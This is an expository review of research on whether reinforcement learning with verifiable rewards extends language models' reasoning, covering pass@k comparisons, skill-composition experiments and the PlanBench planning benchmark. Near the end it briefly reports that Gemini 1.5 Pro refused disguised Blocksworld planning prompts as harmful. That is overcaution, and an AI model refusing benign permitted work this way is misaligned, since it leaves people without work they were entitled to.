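The loss with 256 attempts seems to depend on how long training continues. Most of the single-attempt gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when the score with 256 attempts fell by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, the model gained 3.2 points with one attempt and lost 4.4 with 256. A comparison of six training algorithms also found little difference between the trained models and the base model at 256 attempts. On the new problems, the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with the base model's 69.1%, and on MATH-500 all six scored slightly higher than the base model.

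The trained models solved few problems that their base models had missed. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed and failed on four that the base model had solved.

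Yue and colleagues conclude from results like these that every line of reasoning in the trained model already exists in its base model. They support this with perplexity, a measure that is low when a model gives each token of a text a high probability. The base model's perplexity was as low on the trained model's answers as on its own most typical answers. This evidence is weak because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%. Yet the base model would choose that token only once in 10,000 attempts, and the solution might depend on it.

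Unlike the version trained with RLVR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1's traces stayed well above the base model at every number of attempts. A model of this size could evidently solve more of the problems than it did after RLVR.

Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its score with many attempts improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 also helped a little but did not close the gap.

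### Lucky guesses and flawed traces

With many attempts, a model can be right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who picked 1,024 at random, with repeats allowed, would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Programs are much harder to get right by guessing because they have to pass a set of tests, and the curves crossed on programming problems too.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On grade-school problems, the base and trained models each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23 of its own. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working. The base model solved seven of the remaining hard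 problems, and five of the six that they could judge had a valid trace. The trained model solved six, four of them with a valid trace.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by checking traces on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the trace are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, and used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to judge each trace several times.

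The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k. When the reasoning traces also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, where contamination was not a concern. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC problems, which the base model could already solve within a few attempts. The trained model had no advantage on Minerva, perhaps because Minerva includes physics and free-form answers, while the training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

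The two studies differ in part on what counts as a correct trace. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions by the base model as correct. One is for a problem about the possessions of 900 residents. The method and the answer, 73, are right, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then writes 805 where it should have 905, a second error that cancels the first. A strict judge would reject this trace, although the model clearly did not just guess the answer.

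Wen and colleagues required traces to be complete as well as accurate, so their test may also penalize a base model for skipping steps. They checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand but acknowledge that the judge is sometimes wrong or inconsistent. Their result is good evidence that RLVR makes models write sound solutions more often, but weaker evidence that the base model's rejected solutions were all lucky guesses.

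They also give a reason why a reward for answers alone should improve traces. Suppose a share p of the attempts have sound traces, which lead to the right answer with probability α, while flawed traces do so with probability β. In a large group of attempts, the average score of a sound trace under DeepSeek's algorithm is

(1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 20%, α is 90% and β is 10%, sound traces score +1.46 on average and flawed ones −0.36. Training then favours sound traces as long as α is larger than β. The condition can fail on problems where a bad habit happens to produce the right answer. Even when it holds, flawed traces can survive for a long time. Late in a training run by Wen and colleagues, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but many of those answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

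### Longer training and larger models

Another reply is that the trained models in these comparisons needed longer training. The developers of ProRL-1.5B, who trained a distilled model for much longer on varied tasks, argue that earlier experiments stopped too soon and often covered only one subject. Wen and colleagues report that the developers found new patterns of reasoning after the longer training but also acknowledged a loss on pass@k.

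*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports larger gains. Its 7-billion-parameter model, also trained from a distilled one, improved by 14.5 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 14.6 on the 2025 AIME. Wen and colleagues add that *AceReason-Nemotron* found significant gains in pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts, and that these gains were especially persistent on recent programming problems.

Model size may also matter. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the AIME curves crossed for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 32-billion-parameter one. But size alone can't explain the difference, because DAPO-Qwen-32B fell behind its base model on the AIME.

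The choice of problems may explain some of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports real gains at 128 attempts per problem only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Standard mathematics benchmarks rarely test tasks that pretraining covered so thinly.

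### Which crossings hold up statistically

Many of the published crossings depend on a small number of problems. If a model falls two points behind on a benchmark of 1,000 problems, it has solved only 20 fewer, and a different selection of problems might have reversed the result. Separate error bars at each value of k aren't enough to establish a crossing, because a crossing requires both a lead at small k and a deficit at larger k.

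In September 2026, Yang re-examined nine public models with a test designed to detect crossings. The test puts a single 95% confidence band around the whole curve of differences between the trained model and its base. A crossing counts only if the entire band lies above zero at some number of attempts and below zero at a larger number.

Yang first tested nine models on 1,000 problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one, a 7-billion-parameter model, met the criterion. Its band lay below zero from 114 attempts onwards, but by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the crossings was significant after a correction for testing nine models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models, including the one that met the criterion, as evidence of sharpening.

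The other crossings may still be real. All four of those models fell behind their base models in the raw scores, after between 25 and 74 attempts, and the test had little power to detect small losses. For ProRL, Yang estimates that the test, with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size the data suggested.

The limit on the length of an answer can matter more than the number of attempts. A model that runs out of tokens before it gives an answer gets no credit, and base models often ramble. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, another distilled model with further RLVR, on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

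| Token limit | Base model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Crossing within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Supported |

The tight limit hid a crossing by holding back the base model, but a tight limit can also hold back the trained models. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL hit the limit more often than their base model and scored below it at every number of attempts. With 8,000 tokens, the results did not support a loss for either model.

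Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts each. None of these problems appeared in DeepScaleR's training set.

| Trained model | Gain with 1 attempt (points) | Difference at 128 attempts (points) | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
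| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL's long training therefore did not prevent a loss, but the evidence did not support a loss in either 7-billion-parameter model. We can't attribute the difference to size, because there are only two models of each size and they also differ in their training.

To compare training methods directly, Yang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts. Four copies received 100 RLVR updates with different settings. All four fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts, though only one of these crossings met the strict criterion. At 4,096 attempts they trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, a very small loss compared with their gain of about 23 points with one attempt.

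A fifth copy was trained on written solutions to 1,405 problems. It gained only 12 points with one attempt, but it stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation. On a separate set of 1,000 problems, the base model gave about 18 different answers per problem over 256 attempts, the copy trained on written solutions about 9, and the RLVR copies about 4.

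### Problems lost to a repeated wrong answer

A small overall loss can combine losses on some problems with gains on others. On the 1,060 new problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that their base model had solved at least once. Each also solved about a dozen that the base model had never solved.

Some of these changes are due to chance. An unchanged model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will still fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time. Among the 27 problems that the base model had solved exactly once, ProRL never solved 12, and chance alone would account for about 10. But on the other 15, ProRL's median success rate was seven times the base model's. In Yang's statistical model, success rates on hard problems also rose on average.

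The base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each, and ProRL's success rates on them differ from that by more than chance can explain. Yang split ProRL's 128 attempts at each problem into two halves of 64. ProRL solved one problem 53 times in one half and 52 times in the other, and it never solved the second problem.

In such cases, the model appears to have settled on a wrong answer. More than 99% of attempts at the 33 lost problems ended normally, with a clearly marked answer. On average, a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of attempts, compared with 32% for problems of similar difficulty it had not lost. In about half the cases, this answer was also the base model's most common mistake.

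On one olympiad problem, ProRL's reasoning trace included the step needed to reach the correct answer of 179/250, which was that certain regions overlapped, but later rejected it. ProRL gave the answer 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts.

Yang tested whether ProRL could finish correct solutions begun by the base model, using nine problems that ProRL had persistently failed. ProRL failed every time when given the first 128 tokens, and succeeded in only 17% of attempts when given 4,096 tokens, which was close to the whole solution, so RLVR had evidently changed more than how the model begins an answer.

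Yang also shows that the models' deficit at 128 attempts disappears when the lost problems are excluded, but this is guaranteed, because excluding every loss leaves only the gains. The repeated answers and failed rescues are better evidence that the model was stuck on a mistake.

### Overtraining and rare solutions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trace the losses to updates that can no longer enlarge the capability boundary. Suppose a model solves a training problem once in a group of eight attempts. If its true success rate is one in eight, it is already almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further updates can make the correct answer more reliable, but the problem is already inside the boundary. The updates also keep concentrating probability on a few favoured solutions, which can hurt performance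 on other problems.

The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, making 20 passes through the set. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. By the end, the model was solving 64% of its training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, so most of the updates went to problems it had nearly mastered.

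Despite the overall decline, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during training, mostly early on. A larger number of problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Yuan and colleagues take the newly solvable problems as evidence that RLVR does extend the model's abilities.

When a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed 256 times, how much this means depends on how often the trained model succeeds. One success in 256 attempts is weak evidence of a change, because two equally good models would be equally likely to produce it. Five successes are much stronger evidence, because if the models were equally good, all five would come from the trained model only about 3% of the time. Even then, the base model might have had a low but nonzero success rate.

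In another experiment, they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. DeepSeek's algorithm gets no training signal when every attempt fails, but theirs gave each wrong attempt a negative reward, which made those answers less likely. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model scored higher than the base model on two harder benchmarks. The training may have made rare solutions more common more than it created new ones. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will fail eight times in a row about two times in three, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

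The group's final method gives the most weight to problems with few or no successes. With 256 attempts, it matched the base model on OlympiadBench and beat it by 0.2 points on Minerva and 0.4 on MATH-500. On the 2025 AIME, the base model scored 53.3%. The method raised this to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, in a single training run, while standard training with DeepSeek's algorithm lowered it to 46.7%. Most of the method's benefit therefore came from avoiding losses.

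Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looks at problems that the base model solves only rarely. A small group of attempts at such a problem usually contains no correct solution, so the problem seldom contributes to an update, while updates from other problems keep changing the shared parameters. The model may therefore lose the rare solution before training reinforces it. Zhou proposes keeping the model close to its base on these problems and applying the usual updates elsewhere.

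The mechanism is plausible, but Zhou's figures are poor evidence for it. The paper reports an average of 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones but only 201 among all problems, although the second count should include the first. Its first ordinary training run also has exactly the same scores as the 150-step model of Yue and colleagues on two benchmarks, with both 1 and 256 attempts.

The rarity of correct solutions can't fully explain which problems a model loses. ProRL lost one AIME problem that the base model had solved in 11% of attempts. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would contain a correct solution 60% of the time. The other AIME problem started at the same rate and improved greatly.

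### Small models and short runs

All of these comparisons use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the most careful ones use models with 1.5 or 7 billion. R1-Zero is more than 20 times as large as the largest model compared. Its training took over 100 times as many steps as Yang's controlled runs, and at least three times as many as DeepScaleR's or ProRL's. In nearly all the tests, the model also answers single questions without tools or feedback. Companies such as OpenAI don't release the base models behind their reasoning models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the systems that have made the most striking progress.

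## Whether training can combine old skills into new ones

Nobody can read the trillions of tokens in a base model's training text, so when the model solves a new kind of problem after RLVR, researchers can't tell whether it has combined its skills in a new way or recovered a combination from that text. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by using invented skills. The experimenter makes up functions, facts or puzzles, teaches them to a model, withholds certain combinations and then tests whether reinforcement learning produces them. The experimenter can also choose answers that are hard to guess. A random guess at a five-digit string is right once in 100,000 tries, compared with once in 1,000 for an AIME answer. But the tasks are much simpler than competition mathematics, and most of the models are small.

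### Two functions and their composition

Suppose f moves the first digit of a string to the end, and g adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applied to 47210, f gives 72104 and g gives 77210. Applying g first and then f to the result, written f(g(x)), gives 72107. The opposite order gives 02104. Researchers call f and g atomic skills, and use "composition" to mean applying one to the output of the other. A model can be perfect at both functions and still fail to compose them, for instance by applying each to the original string.

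In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct string functions like these in two stages. The model first practised single functions and trained on its own correct answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded correct output strings. The prompts no longer showed the functions' definitions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned.

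When the second stage covered only single functions, the model became very good at them but could not compose them. Training on simple compositions taught it to compose functions in combinations it had not practised and to handle longer compositions than any in its reinforcement learning. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's single operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

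Better recall of practised combinations can't easily explain the model's success on longer compositions. With 24 functions, there are 576 possible pairs but 13,824 possible triples, and practising the pairs doesn't give the model the answer to any of the triples. The model didn't have to discover the idea of composition, though, because its pretraining text must have contained plenty of nested functions in mathematics and code.

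In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues also respond to the finding that base models catch up with trained models when both get many attempts. They argue that this happens only on tasks where the base model already does well with many attempts, which leaves little room for a new skill to show up.

### Practising skills separately

Other experiments also suggest that practising skills one at a time seldom teaches a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models still failed most problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

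Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, compared reinforcement learning on single functions with reinforcement learning on chains of functions, using the string functions of Yuan and colleagues. They began with a model that had seen worked examples of three-function chains and solved 4.8% of new four-function chains. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on single functions, it solved 14.8%. After the same number of steps on three-function chains, it solved 42.6%.

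Programming is a partial exception. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained models to write programs that simulate a bouncing object. Some training problems had a rotating container and others a rotating object, but none had both. Training improved accuracy on problems with both, although accuracy fell as the problems became more complex. Perhaps a model can add the code for one kind of rotation to the code for the other, whereas a mathematical problem may require an extra idea to connect two techniques.

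### Synthesizer or amplifier

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, ask whether reinforcement learning builds new skills from old ones (a synthesizer) or only makes existing behaviour more frequent (an amplifier). They created biographies of fictional people linked by 39 relations, such as "spouse" and "business partner". The two atomic skills were recalling facts from training and using new facts in the prompt. A question that combines them might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall the partner and the partner's occupation.

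The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on combined questions after supervised training alone, meaning next-token training on worked examples.

| Worked examples | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Sequences with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

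Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the scores of the model that had learned the skills separately. Models that had started with combined questions gained almost nothing. Even with 512 attempts per question, the model that had learned the skills separately still scored well above its version from before reinforcement learning, whereas the two versions of the model that had started with combined questions scored the same by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning synthesizes new skills when a model has mastered the parts, and otherwise only amplifies existing ones.

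The gap at 512 attempts can't establish that training combined old skills into a new one. Amplification would also leave a gap if correct answers were too rare to appear in 512 attempts before training and became common afterward. Before reinforcement learning, the model with separate skills could already answer a quarter to a third of the combined questions, so it had some ability to combine those skills.

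The change in the model's errors is better evidence of learning. Cheng and colleagues looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, its first mistake came on average 18.5% of the way through the chain of facts, and 86% of these mistakes involved facts in the prompt. After training, the first mistake came on average 71.8% of the way through, and 70% involved facts the model had to recall. Even on questions it still failed, the model had become much better at moving between facts in the prompt and facts it recalled.

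### Withheld patterns and longer chains

In the string tasks, the question states which functions to apply and in what order. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, where the model has to find a suitable combination of operations itself. They trained Qwen models on puzzles with three or four numbers and sorted the solutions by pattern, such as A/B + C for 9/3 + 1. In one experiment, they removed this pattern and all its four-number extensions from training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still learned to use the missing patterns, first A/B + C and then its extensions.

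These patterns were missing from the reinforcement learning, but the base model could already write expressions that used them. It very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as much sampling as in training. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the model more about when a pattern was useful than about how to write it.

The models trained on all patterns also solved larger puzzles than they had practised. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the smallest model solved 94% of four-number puzzles, 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles. Accuracy also depended on the shape of the solution. When this model gave a four-number answer that divided one pair of numbers by another, it was correct 88% of the time. For answers such as A/(B − C/D), where a single number comes before a complicated divisor, it was correct 61% of the time. The gap was smaller for the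 7-billion-parameter model, at 91% and 80%. Park and colleagues suggest that the model has to commit to the division before writing the expression that makes it useful. But the model can try out that expression in its trace first, so the order of writing may not be the whole explanation.

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems by making the answer to one problem a quantity in the next. For example, the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3 add up to 7. If the second problem contains the number 1, the combined version calls the first answer X, defines Y as X − 6, and replaces the 1 with Y. The table shows accuracy on chains of three problems, which neither group of models was trained on.

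| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains could come from linking the parts better or from doing each part more reliably. If the three parts succeed independently and at equal rates, 40% success on the whole chain corresponds to about 74% on each part, and 69% corresponds to about 88%.

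Other results from the 4-billion-parameter model suggest that the links do matter. With equal numbers of training problems, the model scored 27.3% on the 2024 AIME after training on chains and 23.3% after training on single problems. It scored 18.4% when Xu and colleagues put two problems in the same prompt without linking them, and 22.8% when they linked the problems but supplied the first answer. The benefit seems to depend on the model finding the first answer and then using it.

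### Composition that has to be seeded

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, June 2026) reported that reinforcement learning could extend a model's existing ability to combine skills but could not create that ability. Its problems used arithmetic modulo 11, in which 7 + 10 = 6, with shuffled symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of steps, and were easier to solve by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, and were easier to solve by working backwards.

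A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first trained on worked examples of both methods chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy on these problems rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. A model first trained on examples of only the forward method barely improved, from 57.0% to 58.3%, and never developed the other method, although using it would have increased its reward.

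The researchers then chained several problems together, with each answer feeding into the next problem. Reinforcement learning produced large gains on chains of three to five problems if the supervised training had included chains of two, but no gain on the chains if it had included only single problems, even though the model could solve their parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

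Ma and Anand (2026) are more sceptical in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They trained models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to write short programs. Reinforcement learning maintained the models' ability to compose but did not extend it to greater depth. Supervised training had created that ability, and it needed only a handful of examples if no shortcut could solve them, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. So the need for supervised examples before reinforcement learning isn't confined to the smallest models.

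Two further experiments by Kong and colleagues fall between these positions. In both, the model had already seen some chains during supervised training. In one, removing 8 of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning reduced accuracy on chains containing those functions. Adding the functions back individually did little for longer chains, but adding back chains that contained them largely restored performance. In the other, they left four functions out of the supervised examples but included them in reinforcement learning. Accuracy on new three-function chains then rose from 15% to 36%, compared with 22% to 55% when the supervised examples covered every function.

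### Why the experiments disagree

The seeding, the task and the model's initial success rate could each explain the disagreement. In the string experiments, pretraining may have already seeded the model, because expressions like f(g(x)) are common in code. Chains of modular arithmetic problems in shuffled symbols are much less familiar. Seeding and the task may matter only because they affect whether the model ever produces a complete solution that the verifier can reward.

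*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026) tested this with the two operations on digits described above, moving the first digit to the end (F) and adding 3 to the first digit (G). Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and only a completely correct solution earned a reward. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on new combined problems before and after reinforcement learning.

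| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 0.5 → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

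The experiment in the fourth row produced both of the disputed results. Before reinforcement learning, all three models had mastered F and G separately but failed every combined test problem in 64 attempts per problem. The two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning, as in *Select and Improve*, while Gemma learned to solve nearly half the problems, as Yuan and colleagues would predict. Qu found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A handful of successes in 128,000 attempts may therefore have been enough for learning to start. Qu found these successes only after seeing the result, so this explanation still needs a test in which someone measures the successes first and predicts which models will learn.

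The third row counts against the claim that a model must first master each part. Those models had encountered G only in combinations and scored close to zero on G alone, yet reinforcement learning made them much better at the combined problems. Being able to do both parts did help models learn from worked examples of combined problems, however. After 100 examples, the models that could do both F and G solved between 4.6% and 54.8% of the problems, while those that could do only F solved none.

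Qu proposes predicting the effect of reinforcement learning from how often the base model produces complete solutions and how reliably it performs each part. If both are high, training should mostly amplify what the model can already do. If only the parts are reliable, the model needs help combining them, and if neither is high, it first has to learn the parts. So far, most of the predictive power comes from the first measurement, and Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that measuring the parts improves the prediction.

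### Problems with no initial successes

If reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success, a developer can try to create one. Sun and colleagues did this in DELTA, a collection of programming tasks for testing whether models can learn new algorithms. One group of tasks is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. The researchers invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in that language. A typical program has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours.

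Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems of this type. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was probably below about one in 4,300. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Rewarding the model for the share of test cases its program passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions.

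The group then took a version of the model trained with partial credit and switched it to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The long wait is plausible if complete solutions were very rare at first. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the model would find a solution only about once every 13 training steps, at 768 attempts per step.

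The model never saw a correct program from a teacher during this training. However, the verifier gave partial credit, so a nearly correct program scored higher than a useless one. Many mathematics problems have no equivalent of partial credit. The models also still struggled when a new problem needed a different kind of idea, for example when a bouncing object's special starting position made its path repeat exactly.

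Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to create the first successes. In each of three rounds, they estimated the difficulty of the training problems from up to 256 attempts at each. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, half that the model could barely solve and half just out of its reach, before applying reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

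The paper also reports that 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems became solvable, but the count is unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lists 86 problems that the base model could not solve, while the paper's benchmark scores imply 53. Some starting scores are suspiciously low. A model distilled from R1 solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. A limit on answer length may have held the distilled model back, in which case some of the improvement could come from shorter answers. Because the method includes distillation, its gains don't measure what reinforcement learning would have achieved alone.

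### Whether a new combination is a new capability

Neither these results nor any future ones could show a new capability if "new" means that the base model gave every correct solution a probability of exactly zero.

The answer changes if "new" means beyond what the model could solve before training in a stated number of attempts. DELTA is then a clear case, with a rise from 0% to 100% at 128 attempts per problem. Gemma's rise from 0% to 50% at 64 attempts also qualifies, as do the questions that only Cheng and colleagues' trained model could answer within 512 attempts. But some of these gains could still come from making extremely rare solutions more common. Xu and colleagues' three-problem chains are a weaker case, since models trained on single problems already solved 40% to 70% of them.

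For someone who takes the model's first answer, all the large gains count as new capabilities, including the gain from learning when to work forwards and when to work backwards. The model that learned this became able to solve long problems of both kinds reliably, even though it learned no new method.

A capability could also count as new if the model has learned a procedure that works beyond the cases it practised. The best evidence for this comes from the string functions and Countdown, where models solved longer compositions and larger puzzles than they had practised. These results count against the view that training only makes practised solutions easier to retrieve. They are weaker evidence of planning. In the string tasks, the prompt gives the plan and the model only has to carry it out, whereas in Countdown and Manufactoria the model has to find a combination that works.

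## Planning problems with familiar and disguised names

In a classical planning problem, as in Countdown, a model has to find a combination of steps that works, and each step also changes which steps are possible next. Kambhampati's group uses a benchmark called PlanBench for such problems. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, which has an ordinary version and a disguised one.

### Three blocks under two sets of names

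Blocksworld has four actions. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives their rules in PDDL, the formal language in which researchers describe planning problems:

| Action | Must be true first | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds X | All three conditions |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
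| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, Y is clear | All three conditions |

Take again the problem in which C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A
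2. Put down C
3. Pick up B
4. Stack B on C
5. Pick up A
6. Stack A on B

Unstacking C clears A, as the fifth action requires, but the hand is then holding C and can't pick up B until it puts C on the table.

In Mystery Blocksworld, the last four actions become "attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B". Anyone who works from the rules can still find the same plan.

With ordinary names, a model can write a good plan without using the rules much, because the words "pick up" already suggest that the blocks on top of a tower must be moved before the one at the bottom. Disguised names remove that hint, so the gap between the model's scores with ordinary and disguised names indicates how much it relied on what the names mean.

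Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured this gap by replacing the names gradually. They gave the same 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older non-reasoning model. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. Most of its failures with new names came from malformed or impossible actions. The 40% score is less impressive than it looks, because the problems came from a pool where the typical solution took only four actions and about one in eight problems already met the goal at the start.

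Names can also affect results for reasons that have little to do with planning. The words in Mystery Blocksworld are misleading as well as unfamiliar, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer because it classed the requests as harmful. Random strings avoid this problem, but a model may split them into more tokens and have more trouble copying them.

### Scores on PlanBench

The standard PlanBench test has 600 Blocksworld problems and the same 600 with disguised names. Each problem has three to five blocks and takes 2 to 16 actions to solve. The table combines scores and prices that Kambhampati and colleagues published in 2025. The models received no worked example.

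| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% | $0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | $3.69 |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | $42.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 42.6% | $2.07 |

The first two are ordinary language models and the other three are reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini did about equally well with ordinary names, but only o1-mini solved any of the disguised problems. So the reasoning models' advantage is more than a general rise in scores.

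An experiment with GPT-4 suggests that the older models could not translate a disguised problem first and then plan. Valmeekam and colleagues put a key in the prompt that translated the disguised names back into the ordinary ones. GPT-4 could solve about a third of the ordinary problems, and language models translate well, so a model that could do both steps in sequence should have scored close to a third, but GPT-4 scored 10%.

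The words in Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time before o1 appeared, so o1-preview might have seen them in training. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore made a new version that replaced the words with random strings, and wrote the whole problem in PDDL. o1-preview's accuracy fell to 37.3%. In a longer study, they found that o1-mini solved only 3.5% of the problems in this version. They also tested o1-preview on 200 Logistics problems, in which trucks and planes deliver packages. It solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with random ones. The lower Blocksworld scores don't prove that the models had memorised the old disguise, because the prompt's format changed along with the names.

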